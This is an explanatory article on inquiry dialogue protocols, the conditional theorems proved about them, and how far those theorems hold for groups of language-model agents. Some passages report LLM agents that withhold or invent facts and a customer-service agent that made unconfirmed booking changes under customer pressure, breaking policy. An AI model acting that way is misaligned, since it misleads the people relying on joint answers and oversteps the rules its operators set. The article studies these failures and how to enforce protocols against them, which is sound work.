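# What provable properties of inquiry dialogue protocols offer AI systems that reason together

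## What an inquiry dialogue is and what can be proved about one

An inquiry dialogue is a rule-governed exchange in which several agents, whether people, programs or both, work together to prove or refute a claim that none of them can settle alone. Since about 2000, researchers in computational argumentation (the part of AI that models reasoning as an exchange of arguments and counterarguments) have written formal rules for such dialogues. For some of these rule sets, they have proved that the dialogue always ends, that its conclusion follows from the participants' combined information, and that it misses nothing relevant. The proofs concern idealised reasoners that work from lists of facts and rules. Developers now build systems in which several language models, each with part of the evidence, exchange messages to reach a joint answer, and it is unclear how much of the theory applies to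 these systems.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) give a small example in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. Four agents must choose where to send evacuees. West City lies across a bridge, East Town lies through a tunnel, and a driveway and some walking trails lead up to North Hill. All four agents have the same seven facts, which wrongly favor West City and East Town: West City has hotels with supplies, East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and a mudslide blocks the trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one fact that the others lack. The first has the river level, which is just below the bridge, and the second has a report that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third has a report that a supply truck is heading for the tunnel, and the fourth has a report that a massive fire blocks the truck. The first two facts together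 imply that the bridge is about to flood, and the other two imply that the tunnel is probably impassable. That leaves North Hill, but no agent can work this out from its own facts alone.

Suppose the four give a joint answer, and an outsider who has seen none of the lists must decide whether to act on it. Their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right, because agents that only repeat the facts they all share will also agree, but on the wrong town. Li and colleagues tested 15 language models on 65 tasks of this kind. Groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer current. On three of the tasks, human groups chose correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had every fact from the start.

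Asking the agents how confident they are may not help either. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe one agent that has information on which type of connector a customer ordered and another that has information on which type was delivered. If there are two equally likely types and the type delivered is independent of the type ordered, each agent's honest estimate of the probability of a match is 50% whichever type it sees, so exchanging estimates gives neither agent new information. If they exchange the types instead, both can immediately determine whether the delivery matches the order.

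A proof about the procedure would give the outsider a better reason for trust. Suppose it showed that whenever agents follow certain rules and behave in a certain way, their exchange ends with the answer that one reasoner holding all the lists would give. The outsider would then not need the lists, but would need to establish that the agents followed the rules and, which is harder, that they behaved as the proof assumes.

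### How inquiry differs from other dialogues

In 1995 the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classified dialogues by the situation that prompts them, the participants' shared goal, and each participant's own aim. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) reprints the scheme, which is outlined below.

| Type | Initial situation | Shared goal | Individual aims |
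|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolve the conflict by verbal means | Persuade the other |
| Inquiry | General ignorance | Growth of knowledge and agreement | Find a "proof" or destroy one |
| Deliberation | Need for action | Reach a decision | Influence the outcome |
| Negotiation | Conflict of interests, need to cooperate | Make a deal | Get the best for oneself |
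| Information-seeking | One party's ignorance | Spread knowledge, reveal positions | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge |
| Eristic (quarrelling) | Conflict and antagonism | A provisional accommodation | Strike the other party and win before onlookers |

Inquiry starts from an open problem, whereas in persuasion someone has a thesis to defend. Nobody in an inquiry already has the answer, unlike a shopkeeper giving a tourist directions to the station. In negotiation, a commitment is a concession of goods or services, so there is no point in asking whether it is true. Deliberation is the most similar to inquiry because it also starts from an open problem, but that problem is practical, and an authority may settle it without general agreement. Walton and Macagno count an inquiry as successful only when all participants accept the same conclusion.

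The evacuation case involves both deliberation and inquiry. Deciding where to send people calls for deliberation, which has to weigh such things as the lack of privacy at the North Hill school. Whether the bridge will be passable is a question for inquiry, because what people want doesn't change how the evidence bears on the answer. Real exchanges mix the two. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) presents a consultation between three medical experts, who could be human or artificial, about whether a patient has depression or hypothyroidism. From the eighth of the nineteen moves, the experts mostly discuss which blood tests to order. The paper classifies the whole consultation as inquiry because its goal is to argue for or against a recommendation, but by the 1995 scheme the later part looks more like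 deliberation.

The distinction between inquiry and persuasion matters for proofs because it determines what counts as a correct outcome. In an inquiry, we can compare the result with what the combined evidence supports. A persuasion dialogue has a winner and a loser, and *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) treats it as a zero-sum game when there are two participants. This is perhaps the main feature that sets it apart from inquiry. An agent trying to win has a reason to withhold a fact that hurts its case, while an agent that only aims to settle the question does not.

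The rules of inquiry and persuasion dialogues mostly do not reflect this difference. Black and Hunter, in *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, whose two-agent system supplies the best-known theorems in this field, compare their rules with Prakken's rules for persuasion and find the resulting dialogues very similar. They argue that the two systems differ in how the agents choose among the legal moves. Bouvy (2011), in *Inquiry dialogues inside a framework for persuasion*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, made the comparison exact by defining two new systems that express Black and Hunter's structure inside Prakken's framework. One adapts the inquiry system, and the other adapts the framework instead. Bouvy also defined functions that convert dialogues from one system to another and proved that the converted dialogues are equivalent to the originals. The adapted inquiry system kept most of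 its fundamental properties, and Bouvy concluded that most research on persuasion is likely to apply to inquiry as well. That would be useful, because Xydis, Castagna and colleagues, in *Applications of Argumentation-based dialogues*, found comparatively little work on inquiry protocols that use argumentation.

A less comfortable consequence is that an agent bent on persuasion can take part in an inquiry without making an illegal move. The philosopher Bailin would be less troubled by this, because in *Argumentation as Inquiry* she holds that even a dispute in which each side wants to win has the structure of inquiry, provided both sides follow the rules of cooperative argument. But the norms she names for disputes, openness and a willingness to concede to the most defensible position, do not oblige anyone to volunteer a fact, so the agent that has news of the dam could concede every good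 argument put to it without ever sharing that news.

### The parts of a dialogue system

In an inquiry dialogue about whether evacuees can reach West City, each agent has a *belief base*, the finite set of facts and rules it privately holds. Beliefs are ranked because some sources are better than others; Black and Hunter suggest that an established clinical guideline might outrank a small trial. A formal system also needs some agent's belief base to contain the connecting rule, "if the river is just below the bridge and the dam releases water, the bridge floods". In the evacuation task, no agent is given this rule, so a language model has to supply it from its training. This is an early sign of a problem, since nobody can write out a language model's full belief base.

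An *argument* is a minimal consistent set of premises together with the claim derived from them. The river level, the dam release and the connecting rule form an argument for "the bridge floods". The claim needs all three premises, so the set is minimal, but it would not be if it also included the West City hotels. The river level and the dam release are known to different agents, so neither agent can build the argument alone.

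The opposing argument is that evacuees can reach West City because the bridge is open. Suppose a second connecting rule extends the flood argument to conclude that the bridge is not open. The extended argument contradicts a premise of the opposing argument, and it is a *defeater* if it ranks at least as high as the part it attacks. An argument ranks only as high as its least reliable premise, so a doubtful report about the dam would weaken the whole attack. A defeater may have defeaters of its own, such as an argument based on news that the operator has cancelled the release. Arranging the arguments in a *dialectical tree*, with each argument's defeaters beneath it, shows whether the argument at the top stands.

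An agent's assertions go into its *commitment store*, a public record separate from its belief base. Prakken's example of the difference is an accused person who publicly defends his innocence while knowing that he is guilty. In Black and Hunter's system, assertions are never removed from the store, and each agent may use the other's assertions in its own arguments, which is how the two could build a joint argument about the bridge. A conclusion can still change when a new defeater arrives. Walton, in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, describes a stricter ideal of inquiry in which a statement, once accepted, stays accepted to the end, and he grants that this ideal fails where opinions conflict and uncertainty is high.

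The *protocol* is the set of public rules that determine which moves are legal at each point. A *strategy* is an agent's private rule for choosing among the legal moves, and it may depend on anything in the agent's belief base. Under the *exhaustive strategy*, an agent makes every legal move that might be relevant before it agrees to close the dialogue. When the dialogue ends, a fixed rule determines its *outcome* from the commitment stores, so anyone with the transcript can recalculate it.

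The standard for judging that outcome is the *pooled benchmark*, the result that a single reasoner would reach from the union of all the agents' belief bases. The single agent with every fact in the experiments of Li and colleagues is a rough empirical counterpart. Black and Hunter give two reasons why agents might hold a dialogue instead of merging their belief bases: merging may violate privacy, as with medical records, and large belief bases may be impractical to transmit. A dialogue is a directed search that brings out only what could bear on the topic. They also admit that the benchmark is not always the right ideal. When a medical student discusses a diagnosis with a consultant, the best result might be the one the consultant would reach by ignoring the student.

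### Guarantees are conditional

Researchers prove or check four properties. *Conformance* means that every move was legal under the protocol, and *termination* that the dialogue ends after finitely many moves. For the other two, let Σ₁, …, Σₙ be the agents' belief bases and φ a claim on the topic:

- *soundness*: if the dialogue concludes φ, then the pooled benchmark computed from Σ₁ ∪ … ∪ Σₙ concludes φ;
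- *completeness*: if the pooled benchmark computed from Σ₁ ∪ … ∪ Σₙ concludes φ, then the dialogue concludes φ.

No protocol has the last two properties unconditionally. Each theorem establishes a property only for dialogues whose participants meet its premises. Black and Hunter prove termination, soundness and completeness for dialogues with finite belief bases in which both agents follow the exhaustive strategy at every turn. That strategy also restricts an agent to arguments it can build from its own beliefs and the other's commitment store, so the premise excludes agents that make things up as well as agents that withhold arguments. If a premise fails, the outcome may still be right, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

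The protocol alone guarantees very little. In Black and Hunter's system, an agent may always move to close, and two consecutive closing moves end the dialogue. So one agent can open an inquiry, the other can move to close, and the first can agree, ending a legal dialogue in which neither has asserted anything. An overseer can check from the transcript whether the agents followed the protocol, because the protocol refers only to public information, but not whether they had more to contribute, because that depends on their belief bases, which are not recorded there.

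Language models may not behave as the completeness theorems assume. Li and colleagues found that their agents could integrate facts once someone had disclosed them, but often failed to bring out facts that only one agent had. This suggests that a designer cannot take it for granted that agents will follow the exhaustive strategy, though it does not refute any completeness theorem, since the theorems assume that they do. Chu and Shen distinguish such omissions from failures to use information an agent has received. In a lookup task where one agent had a query and the other had the table of answers, the small model Gemma-4-E4B left out the query in 32 of 50 exchanges. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that received a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and all 25 when it had more room to reason. These are modest models on artificial tasks,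 but the Qwen errors bear on another, easily overlooked assumption of the theorems, that an agent finds every argument its information allows.

### Three meanings of "sound" and "complete"

"Sound" and "complete" have older meanings in logic, where they relate derivation to truth, so readers can easily take a dialogue theorem to prove more than it does. A logic is sound if whatever its rules derive from a set of premises is true in every interpretation that makes all the premises true. It is complete if its rules can derive everything that is true in all those interpretations.

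For a dialogue, soundness and completeness compare the outcome with the pooled benchmark, not with the truth. If the report about the dam is false and no agent has any evidence against it, a sound and complete dialogue will still conclude that the bridge is about to flood, because a single reasoner with all the agents' beliefs would. Some work uses a different benchmark. Black and Hunter point out that Prakken's soundness result for persuasion compares the outcome with the arguments implicit in the dialogue itself, so it does not account for anything the participants left undisclosed.

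Computer scientists use "sound" and "complete" in another way for interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a prover it has no reason to trust. Completeness there means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true statement with high probability. Soundness means that even a dishonest prover has only a small probability of getting the verifier to accept a false one. This soundness has to hold against every strategy the prover might adopt, while the dialogue theorems assume that every participant follows a particular strategy. Someone who reads "provably sound" in the interactive-proof sense will believe that a dialogue protocol withstands liars, which the theorem does not show. From here on, unqualified "sound" and "complete" have the dialogue sense.

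## A two-agent inquiry system worked through

Black and Hunter published their inquiry system in *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* in 2009. It grew out of Black's doctoral research at University College London, and Black explains nearly the same rules at greater length in *A Generative Framework for Argumentation-Based Inquiry Dialogues* (2006). The research was meant to inform CREDO, a Cancer Research UK project on software for the many people who care for a breast cancer patient. In one scenario, a general practitioner's software agent has the patient's symptoms and a central agent has the official referral guideline. They pool the relevant parts of what they know and work out how urgently to refer the patient while the patient is still in the consulting room.

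The system is small enough to run by hand. It has a logic for building and comparing arguments, a protocol for each of two kinds of dialogue, and one strategy.

### Beliefs, arguments and defeat

A belief is a pair (φ, L), where φ is a fact or a rule. A fact is a *literal*, a simple statement such as *preg* ("the patient is pregnant") or its negation ¬*preg*. A rule has the form α₁ ∧ … ∧ αₙ → β, where every α and β is a literal. L is the *preference level*, a positive whole number that is lower for more preferred beliefs.

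Black and Hunter adapt their logic from Defeasible Logic Programming, which García and Simari designed for a single reasoner. The original also has strict rules and facts that nothing can defeat. Black and Hunter leave these out and treat every belief as open to challenge, because medical knowledge is often unreliable. A belief base may contain both a statement and its negation. Black gives the example of a doctor whose patient has symptoms that strongly suggest a disease but tests negative for it.

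Agents can apply rules only forwards. An agent with *preg* and *preg* → ¬*mam* can derive ¬*mam* ("the patient should not have a mammogram"), but an agent with *mam* and the same rule cannot derive ¬*preg*. An argument ⟨Φ, φ⟩ consists of a support Φ, which is the set of beliefs it uses, and a claim φ. Its preference level is the highest number attached to any belief in its support.

Two arguments conflict when the claim of one is the negation of the claim of the other. An argument A attacks an argument B if A conflicts with B itself or with a smaller argument contained in B, such as the one for a premise. Whether the attack succeeds depends on how A's level compares with the level of the part it attacks:

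- if A's number is lower, A is a *proper defeater* of B;
- if the numbers are equal, A is a *blocking defeater* of B;
- if A's number is higher, the attack fails.

When an argument combines a solid fact with a doubtful rule, an attack on the fact has to match the fact's level, even though the argument as a whole ranks much lower.

To find out whether an argument stands, an agent builds its dialectical tree, subject to three restrictions along each branch. First, no argument may repeat an earlier one or part of an earlier one, which rules out circular argumentation. Second, the arguments on the root's side must be consistent with one another, as must those on the opposing side. Third, only a proper defeater may answer a blocking defeater. With this last restriction, García and Simari wanted to prevent a claim from winning merely because it has more arguments of equal strength behind it.

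The agent then marks the tree from the bottom up. A node is defeated (D) if at least one of its children is undefeated, and undefeated (U) otherwise, so a node without children is always undefeated. If the root is marked U, its claim is *warranted*.

Black and Hunter illustrate this with an agent that has the following eight beliefs:

| Facts | Rules |
|---|---|
| (*a*, 1) | (*a* → *c*, 3) |
| (¬*a*, 1) | (*b* → ¬*c*, 2) |
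| (*b*, 2) | (*d* → ¬*b*, 1) |
| (*d*, 1) | (¬*a* → ¬*b*, 1) |

Is *c* warranted? The argument for it uses *a* and *a* → *c*, so its level is 3. It has two defeaters:

- The argument from *b* to ¬*c* has level 2 and attacks the whole argument, so it is a proper defeater. It is itself defeated by the argument from *d* to ¬*b*, which has level 1 and attacks *b* at level 2. The argument from ¬*a* to ¬*b* would do the same job, but it would be on the root's side, and the root relies on *a*.
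- The fact ¬*a* has level 1 and attacks *a*, which also has level 1, so it is a blocking defeater. The only possible reply is *a*, which is already part of the root and would only block in turn, so ¬*a* has no children and is undefeated.

One undefeated child is enough to defeat the root, so *c* is not warranted. A tie between opposing arguments over a premise therefore counts against the argument that relies on that premise.

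### Moves and stores

The two agents take turns, and each turn is one of three moves. *Open* starts a dialogue on a topic, *assert* puts forward an argument with its support, and *close* proposes to end the current dialogue. Black and Hunter believe the system would extend easily to more agents, who would speak in a fixed order and address every move to everyone.

The agents can hold two kinds of dialogue. In an *argument inquiry*, the topic is a rule, and the agents try to build arguments for its conclusion without testing whether those arguments survive attack. In a *warrant inquiry*, the topic is a fact, and the agents build a dialectical tree to test an argument for it. Any argument in the tree may need beliefs from both agents, so they can open argument inquiries inside a warrant inquiry, and more inside those. They cannot open a warrant inquiry inside another dialogue.

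The dialogue uses two kinds of public record. Each agent has a commitment store, which starts empty. Whenever the agent asserts an argument, it adds the argument's support to its store. (The formal definition in the 2009 paper adds the support to the other agent's store, probably a leftover from the thesis, which labels each move with its receiver instead of its sender. The paper's prose and worked examples use the speaker's store.) Each argument inquiry also has a *query store*, a fixed list of the literals for which the agents should seek arguments. Opening an inquiry on α₁ ∧ … ∧ αₙ → β creates the query store {α₁, …, αₙ, β}. The list includes β as well as the premises because one of the agents may know another way to reach β.

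A dialogue ends with a *matched close*, in which the two agents make consecutive moves to close that dialogue. A single close doesn't bind either agent to stop, because the other agent may still have something to assert, and that may give the first agent something new to say. Any inner dialogue has to end before the outer one can.

### Which moves are legal

At each point, the rules of the innermost unfinished dialogue apply:

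| Move | Legal in an argument inquiry if | Legal in a warrant inquiry if |
|---|---|---|
| Assert an argument | its claim is in the query store, and neither agent has asserted the same argument before | it is the first argument for the topic or it would change the tree, and neither agent has asserted it before |
| Open an argument inquiry on a rule | the rule's conclusion is in the query store, and neither agent has opened an inquiry on that rule before | the rule's conclusion is the topic and nobody has yet asserted an argument for the topic, or the negation of its conclusion follows from the two commitment stores together; in both cases, neither agent has opened an inquiry on that rule before |
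| Close | always | always |

The first argument either agent asserts for the topic of a warrant inquiry becomes the *root argument*, and no later argument can replace it. The agents build the tree below the root from the union of their commitment stores.

All these conditions refer only to public matter: earlier moves, the query store and the commitment stores.

The outcome also depends only on public information. An argument inquiry returns every argument that can be built from the two commitment stores and whose claim is in the query store. A warrant inquiry returns the root argument if it is undefeated and nothing otherwise, so an empty result can mean either that the agents found no argument for the topic or that the one they found was defeated.

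The thesis has a slightly stricter rule for assertions in an argument inquiry than the 2009 paper. The thesis rule forbids an agent to assert an argument whose whole support is already in the commitment stores, while the paper's rule forbids only repeating the same argument. A 17-move example that appears in both works fits only the thesis rule, because under the paper's rule the agent that closes at move 12 would still have an argument to assert. The extra assertions allowed by the paper's rule make the dialogue longer but add no beliefs to the commitment stores.

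### The exhaustive strategy

The protocol usually leaves an agent with several legal moves. The exhaustive strategy picks one of them as follows:

1. Find every legal assertion whose argument the agent can build from its own belief base and the other agent's commitment store. If there are any, make one of them.
2. If there are none, find every legal opening of an argument inquiry on a rule in the agent's own belief base. If there are any, make one of them.
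3. If there are none of these either, close.

When an agent has more than one possible move at a step, it chooses using an arbitrary numbering of the literals. The two belief bases, the numbering and the opening move therefore determine the entire dialogue. Black assumes that some higher-level planner outside the system chooses the opening move by deciding when to start a dialogue and on what topic. Black also assumes that belief bases stay the same throughout, so an agent does not add the other's assertions to its own beliefs.

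Unlike the protocol, the strategy refers to an agent's private beliefs in each of its first two steps, so agents with different belief bases may correctly make different moves given the same public record.

A short example from the thesis shows how the strategy moves information between agents. Agent 1 has *a* and *b* → *c*, agent 2 has *a* → *b*, and agent 1 wants an argument for *c*. Agent 1 opens an inquiry on *b* → *c*, which puts *b* and *c* in the query store. Agent 2 cannot build an argument for either, but it has a rule that leads to *b*, so it opens an inner inquiry on *a* → *b*. This puts *a* in the current query store. Agent 1 had *a* from the start, but can legally assert it only now that agent 2's rule has made it relevant, and it does so. Agent 2 combines *a* with its own rule and asserts an argument for *b*, after which both agents close the inner inquiry. Agent 1 then asserts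 the full argument for *c*, and two more closes end the dialogue after nine moves.

Agents following the exhaustive strategy make some useless moves. Black also defines a "pruned tree" strategy for warrant inquiries, proves that it too is sound and complete, and shows that its trees are never larger than the exhaustive strategy's and are sometimes smaller.

### The mammogram dialogue

Black and Hunter apply the system to a patient with breast pain whose surgeon must decide whether to order a mammogram. They warn that the medical content is only illustrative. The patient's agent has the facts and the surgeon's agent has the rules:

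| Patient's agent | Surgeon's agent |
|---|---|
| (*pain*, 1): the patient has breast pain | (*pain* ∧ *nonCyc* → *mam*, 3): non-cyclical breast pain calls for a mammogram |
| (*nonCyc*, 1): the pain is non-cyclical | (*preg* → ¬*mam*, 1): a pregnant patient should not have one |
| (*preg*, 2): the patient is pregnant | |

Neither agent can build an argument for or against a mammogram alone. Both follow the exhaustive strategy, which produces these 17 moves:

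| Move | Agent | Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surgeon's | Opens a warrant inquiry on *mam* | The topic comes from outside the system |
| 2 | Patient's | Closes the warrant inquiry | It has no argument for *mam* and no rules |
| 3 | Surgeon's | Opens an argument inquiry on *pain* ∧ *nonCyc* → *mam* | It lacks the facts but has a rule for the topic; the query store is {*pain*, *nonCyc*, *mam*} |
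| 4 | Patient's | Asserts *pain* | *pain* is in the query store |
| 5 | Surgeon's | Closes the argument inquiry | Without *nonCyc* it cannot use its rule |
| 6 | Patient's | Asserts *nonCyc* | *nonCyc* is in the query store |
| 7 | Surgeon's | Asserts the argument for *mam* | It can now combine both facts with its rule; this becomes the root argument |
| 8 | Patient's | Closes the argument inquiry | It has nothing to add |
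| 9 | Surgeon's | Closes the argument inquiry | Matched close |
| 10 | Patient's | Closes the warrant inquiry | It has *preg*, but no rule that makes an argument of it |
| 11 | Surgeon's | Opens an argument inquiry on *preg* → ¬*mam* | *mam* now follows from the commitment stores, so a rule against it is relevant; the query store is {*preg*, ¬*mam*} |
| 12 | Patient's | Asserts *preg* | *preg* is in the query store |
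| 13 | Surgeon's | Asserts the argument for ¬*mam* | It can now use its second rule |
| 14 | Patient's | Closes the argument inquiry | It has nothing to add |
| 15 | Surgeon's | Closes the argument inquiry | Matched close |
| 16 | Patient's | Closes the warrant inquiry | It has nothing to add |
| 17 | Surgeon's | Closes the warrant inquiry | Matched close, which ends the whole dialogue |

The commitment stores together now contain all five beliefs, and the tree has two nodes. The root argument, for a mammogram, rests on beliefs with levels 1, 1 and 3, so its level is 3. The argument against rests on beliefs with levels 2 and 1, so its level is 2. Since 2 is lower than 3, the argument against is a proper defeater of the root. The root argument cannot be used to defeat it in turn, because the root argument's level is too high and it already appears in the branch. The argument against is therefore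 undefeated and the root is defeated, so the dialogue returns nothing.

The result depends on the levels. If the belief that the patient is pregnant had level 3, perhaps because the record was old, the argument against a mammogram would be only a blocking defeater, but it would still defeat the root. At level 4, the attack would fail and the dialogue would return the argument for a mammogram.

An empty result means only that the argument for a mammogram does not stand, not that the agents recommend against one. To establish ¬*mam*, they would have to hold another warrant inquiry with ¬*mam* as its topic. With the same beliefs, that dialogue also takes 17 moves, and it returns the pregnancy argument because the level 3 argument for a mammogram cannot defeat it.

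The example also shows how the system limits disclosure. The patient's agent reveals the pregnancy only at move 12, after the surgeon's agent has opened an inquiry that makes it relevant. Without a rule about pregnancy, the surgeon's agent would have closed at move 11, and the pregnancy would have stayed private.

### What the theorems state

For legal dialogues between two agents with finite belief bases Σ₁ and Σ₂ who both follow the exhaustive strategy, Black and Hunter prove the following:

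- **Termination.** Every such dialogue reaches a matched close after finitely many moves.
- **Soundness.** Every argument that an argument inquiry returns can be built from Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂. If a warrant inquiry returns its root argument, that argument is undefeated in the tree built from Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂.
- **Completeness.** When an argument inquiry ends, it returns every argument that can be built from Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂ for a literal in its query store. When a warrant inquiry ends, it returns its root argument if that argument is undefeated in the tree built from Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂.

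In a warrant inquiry, the tree that the agents build from their commitment stores is identical to the one that a single reasoner with all their beliefs would build from the same root. Soundness and completeness follow from this stronger result. The theorems hold however the beliefs are divided between the agents.

Because of the phrase "the same root", the completeness result for warrant inquiries concerns one argument for the topic, not the topic itself. Suppose agent 1 has *p*, *p* → *t*, *q* and *q* → *t*, all at level 2, and agent 2 has only ¬*p*, at level 1. Agent 1 opens a warrant inquiry on *t* and agent 2 closes. If the numbering favors *p*, agent 1 then asserts the argument from *p*, and agent 2 defeats it with ¬*p*. Agent 1 still has an unchallenged argument from *q*, but asserting it would not change the tree below the first argument, so the move is illegal. Both agents close,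 and the dialogue returns nothing after six moves, although a single reasoner with all five beliefs would find *t* warranted. If the numbering had favored *q*, the dialogue would have returned an argument for *t*.

This is consistent with the theorem, because the root argument is defeated. But it means a warrant inquiry can fall short of the pooled benchmark when there are several arguments for the topic, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule can determine whether it does.

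### What earlier inquiry protocols lacked

Black and Hunter knew of only two other groups that had proposed inquiry protocols, and neither had supplied a strategy. Without a strategy, a protocol determines which dialogues are legal but not which one will take place, so it is hard to prove anything about the outcome. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud had used agent "attitudes", which narrow down the legal moves but do not usually leave just one. A "thoughtful" agent, for instance, asserts only claims for which it has an acceptable argument.

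The inquiry protocol of Amgoud, Maudet, Parsons and Wooldridge can also miss arguments that the agents could have built. In Black's example, two agents seek support for *a*. One has the rule *b* → *a*, and the other has *c* and *c* → *a*. The first asserts its rule, the second accepts it, both pass, and the dialogue ends without an argument for *a*, even though the second agent could have built one alone. In Black and Hunter's system, an inquiry on *b* → *a* would put *a* itself in the query store, and the second agent would assert its argument at the next move. Black adds that Amgoud and colleagues deliberately kept their protocols simple to study their properties.

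McBurney and Parsons let agents exchange and weigh arguments, but not construct an argument together. The mammogram dialogue could not start under that restriction, because each argument in it combines the patient's facts with one of the surgeon's rules.

Some systems outside these two groups had soundness and completeness results, but only under assumptions about who knows what. One distributed version of Defeasible Logic Programming required that an agent be able to build each argument alone. Bentahar, Alam and Maamar allowed agents to exchange partial arguments, but assumed that both agents had the same rules. The mammogram case violates both assumptions.

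## Turning a language model's sentences into legal moves

Black and Hunter's theorems cover only legal dialogues, so the first premise to check is that the agents follow the protocol. The two programs in the mammogram example do so automatically, because they produce moves in exactly the format the protocol requires. A language model produces sentences, which have to be interpreted before anyone can check whether they are legal moves. If the agent with the dam report writes, "I'd avoid the bridge, they're about to open the sluices upstream," someone has to decide whether this is an assertion, what it claims and what premises it gives. Following the protocol therefore requires that the moves come in a legal order and that the record of each move match what the model wrote. Designers can enforce the order, but ensuring the match is much harder.

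### Rules an outsider can check

In the 1990s, several groups tried to standardise the messages sent between programs from different makers. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) defined messages partly by the sender's state of mind: an agent that informs another of φ respects the standard only if it believes φ. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, asked how anyone could test a program against such a definition. Checking the form of a program's messages is trivial, but nobody could check the belief behind them, because nobody knew how to attribute beliefs of FIPA's kind to a program. Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic Issues in the Verification of Agent Communication Languages*, calls a semantics verifiable if an independent observer can determine whether an agent conforms to it.

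Wooldridge's own 1999 proposal replaces belief with a notion of knowledge defined in terms of the program itself. A program's local state is its current position in its code and the contents of its memory. The program knows φ if φ is true in every state of the whole system in which the program's local state is the same as it is now. To test for conformance, one derives a logical theory of the system's possible runs from the code and tries to prove that the program knows φ whenever it sends "inform φ".

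Wooldridge verifies a simple example system in this way, but the method helps little with language models. The proof needs a formal description of how every participant behaves, and nobody can extract one from a large model's weights. The standard is also too strict for an inquiry. Knowledge in this sense must be true, so an agent breaks the rule even if it passes on a false report about the dam in good faith.

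In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh rejected definitions based on mental states because nobody can uniformly determine the beliefs and intentions of agents that different people have built in different ways. Singh instead defined a message's meaning as the public commitment its sender takes on. In an auction, for example, a bidder owes the price whether or not they meant to buy. An agent that asserts that the dam is about to release water is likewise answerable for that statement, and an observer can check whether the agent later contradicts itself or fails to answer a challenge.

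Black and Hunter's commitment stores fit this approach. In *Using Enthymemes in an Inquiry Dialogue System*, Black and Hunter (2008) call it straightforward to check conformance with a protocol of this kind. But the soundness theorem assumes that agents do not make up premises, which is something like a sincerity requirement. That requirement is part of the strategy, not the protocol, so it is as hard to check as FIPA's.

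### Withholding illegal moves

Developers usually write an agent's rules into its prompt and rely on the model to follow them. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, presents a software library that enforces the rules instead. It treats a session with a model as a protocol P = (S, A, s₀, F, δ), where S is a finite set of states, A a finite set of actions, s₀ the initial state and F the set of final states. The transition relation δ gives the states to which an action may lead. An action is legal in a state if δ defines at least one transition for it there. When a developer defines a protocol, the library checks five conditions and rejects the protocol if any of them fails:

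- there is at least one final state;
- final states allow no actions;
- every legal action leads to at least one state;
- every state is reachable from s₀;
- a final state is reachable from every state.

The last condition rules out dead ends, but it does not guarantee that a session will end, because a protocol may still let the participants repeat the same moves indefinitely.

On each turn, the library works out which actions are legal and offers the model only the tools for those actions (tools are functions that the model can call, such as one that cancels a booking). If the model calls another tool, the library returns an error before the call has any effect. In the first live run, a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on its list. Sikaroudi then changed the prompt to explain that tools become available step by step.

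Sikaroudi tested the library on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which one model plays a customer-service agent and another plays the customer. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and obtain an explicit "yes" before making it. The enforced agent had two states, *chatting* and *confirmed*. In *chatting* it could only look things up. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moved it to *confirmed*, where it could also make changes. To test the rule, Sikaroudi instructed the simulated customers to refuse the first request for confirmation with words like "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if the agent asked again.

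| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Task-runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Enforced | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Enforced | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The enforced agent could only have scored zero because, as Sikaroudi points out, the metric and the gate use the same test for "yes". The test is also crude, since "yes, but not that one" would pass it. Only the standard agent's figures are informative. Sikaroudi read the customer's last message before 49 of that agent's unconfirmed changes. In 47 cases the customer had pushed back or confirmed nothing, and in the other two the customer had said "go ahead".

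The standard agent running on Haiku never broke the rule with cooperative customers, so a test without pressure would have suggested that the prompt was enough. Checking only the final bookings would also have missed 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change in the first Haiku run under pressure. Those 8 earned full marks because the bookings ended up as the customers wanted.

The enforced agent's pass rate did not differ significantly from the standard agent's with either model (p = 0.17 for Haiku and 0.80 for gpt-4.1), although samples of this size could miss a modest drop. Of the 13 Haiku task-runs that only the standard agent passed, 11 ended with the enforced agent transferring a reluctant customer to a human. Sikaroudi added three sentences to the prompt to discourage this before running gpt-4.1, so it is unclear whether the new wording or the change of model explains the better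 result.

The same device would suit an inquiry dialogue. A program could keep the query store and the commitment stores, work out after each move what the next agent may legally assert or open, and reject every other move except closing, which is always legal in Black and Hunter's protocol. The airline gate can hold back a change until the customer says yes because that answer is public. A gate on closing would have to block the move until the agent had nothing left to contribute, which can be determined only from the agent's private belief base.

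### Keeping several agents in step

An inquiry needs at least two agents, and if they run as separate programs they can deadlock, with each waiting for a message that the other will never send. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a small programming language that rules out deadlock by construction. The language is built from message sequence charts, which are standard diagrams of an exchange, with a vertical line for each participant and arrows for the messages between them.

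The designer writes a *global workflow*, a single program that describes the whole exchange between agents. It consists of messages from one agent to another, actions that one agent performs alone, conditionals and loops. Each conditional or loop has an owner, the one agent that decides which branch to take or whether to repeat the loop. An action may be a call to a language model or a tool, or a decision by a human.

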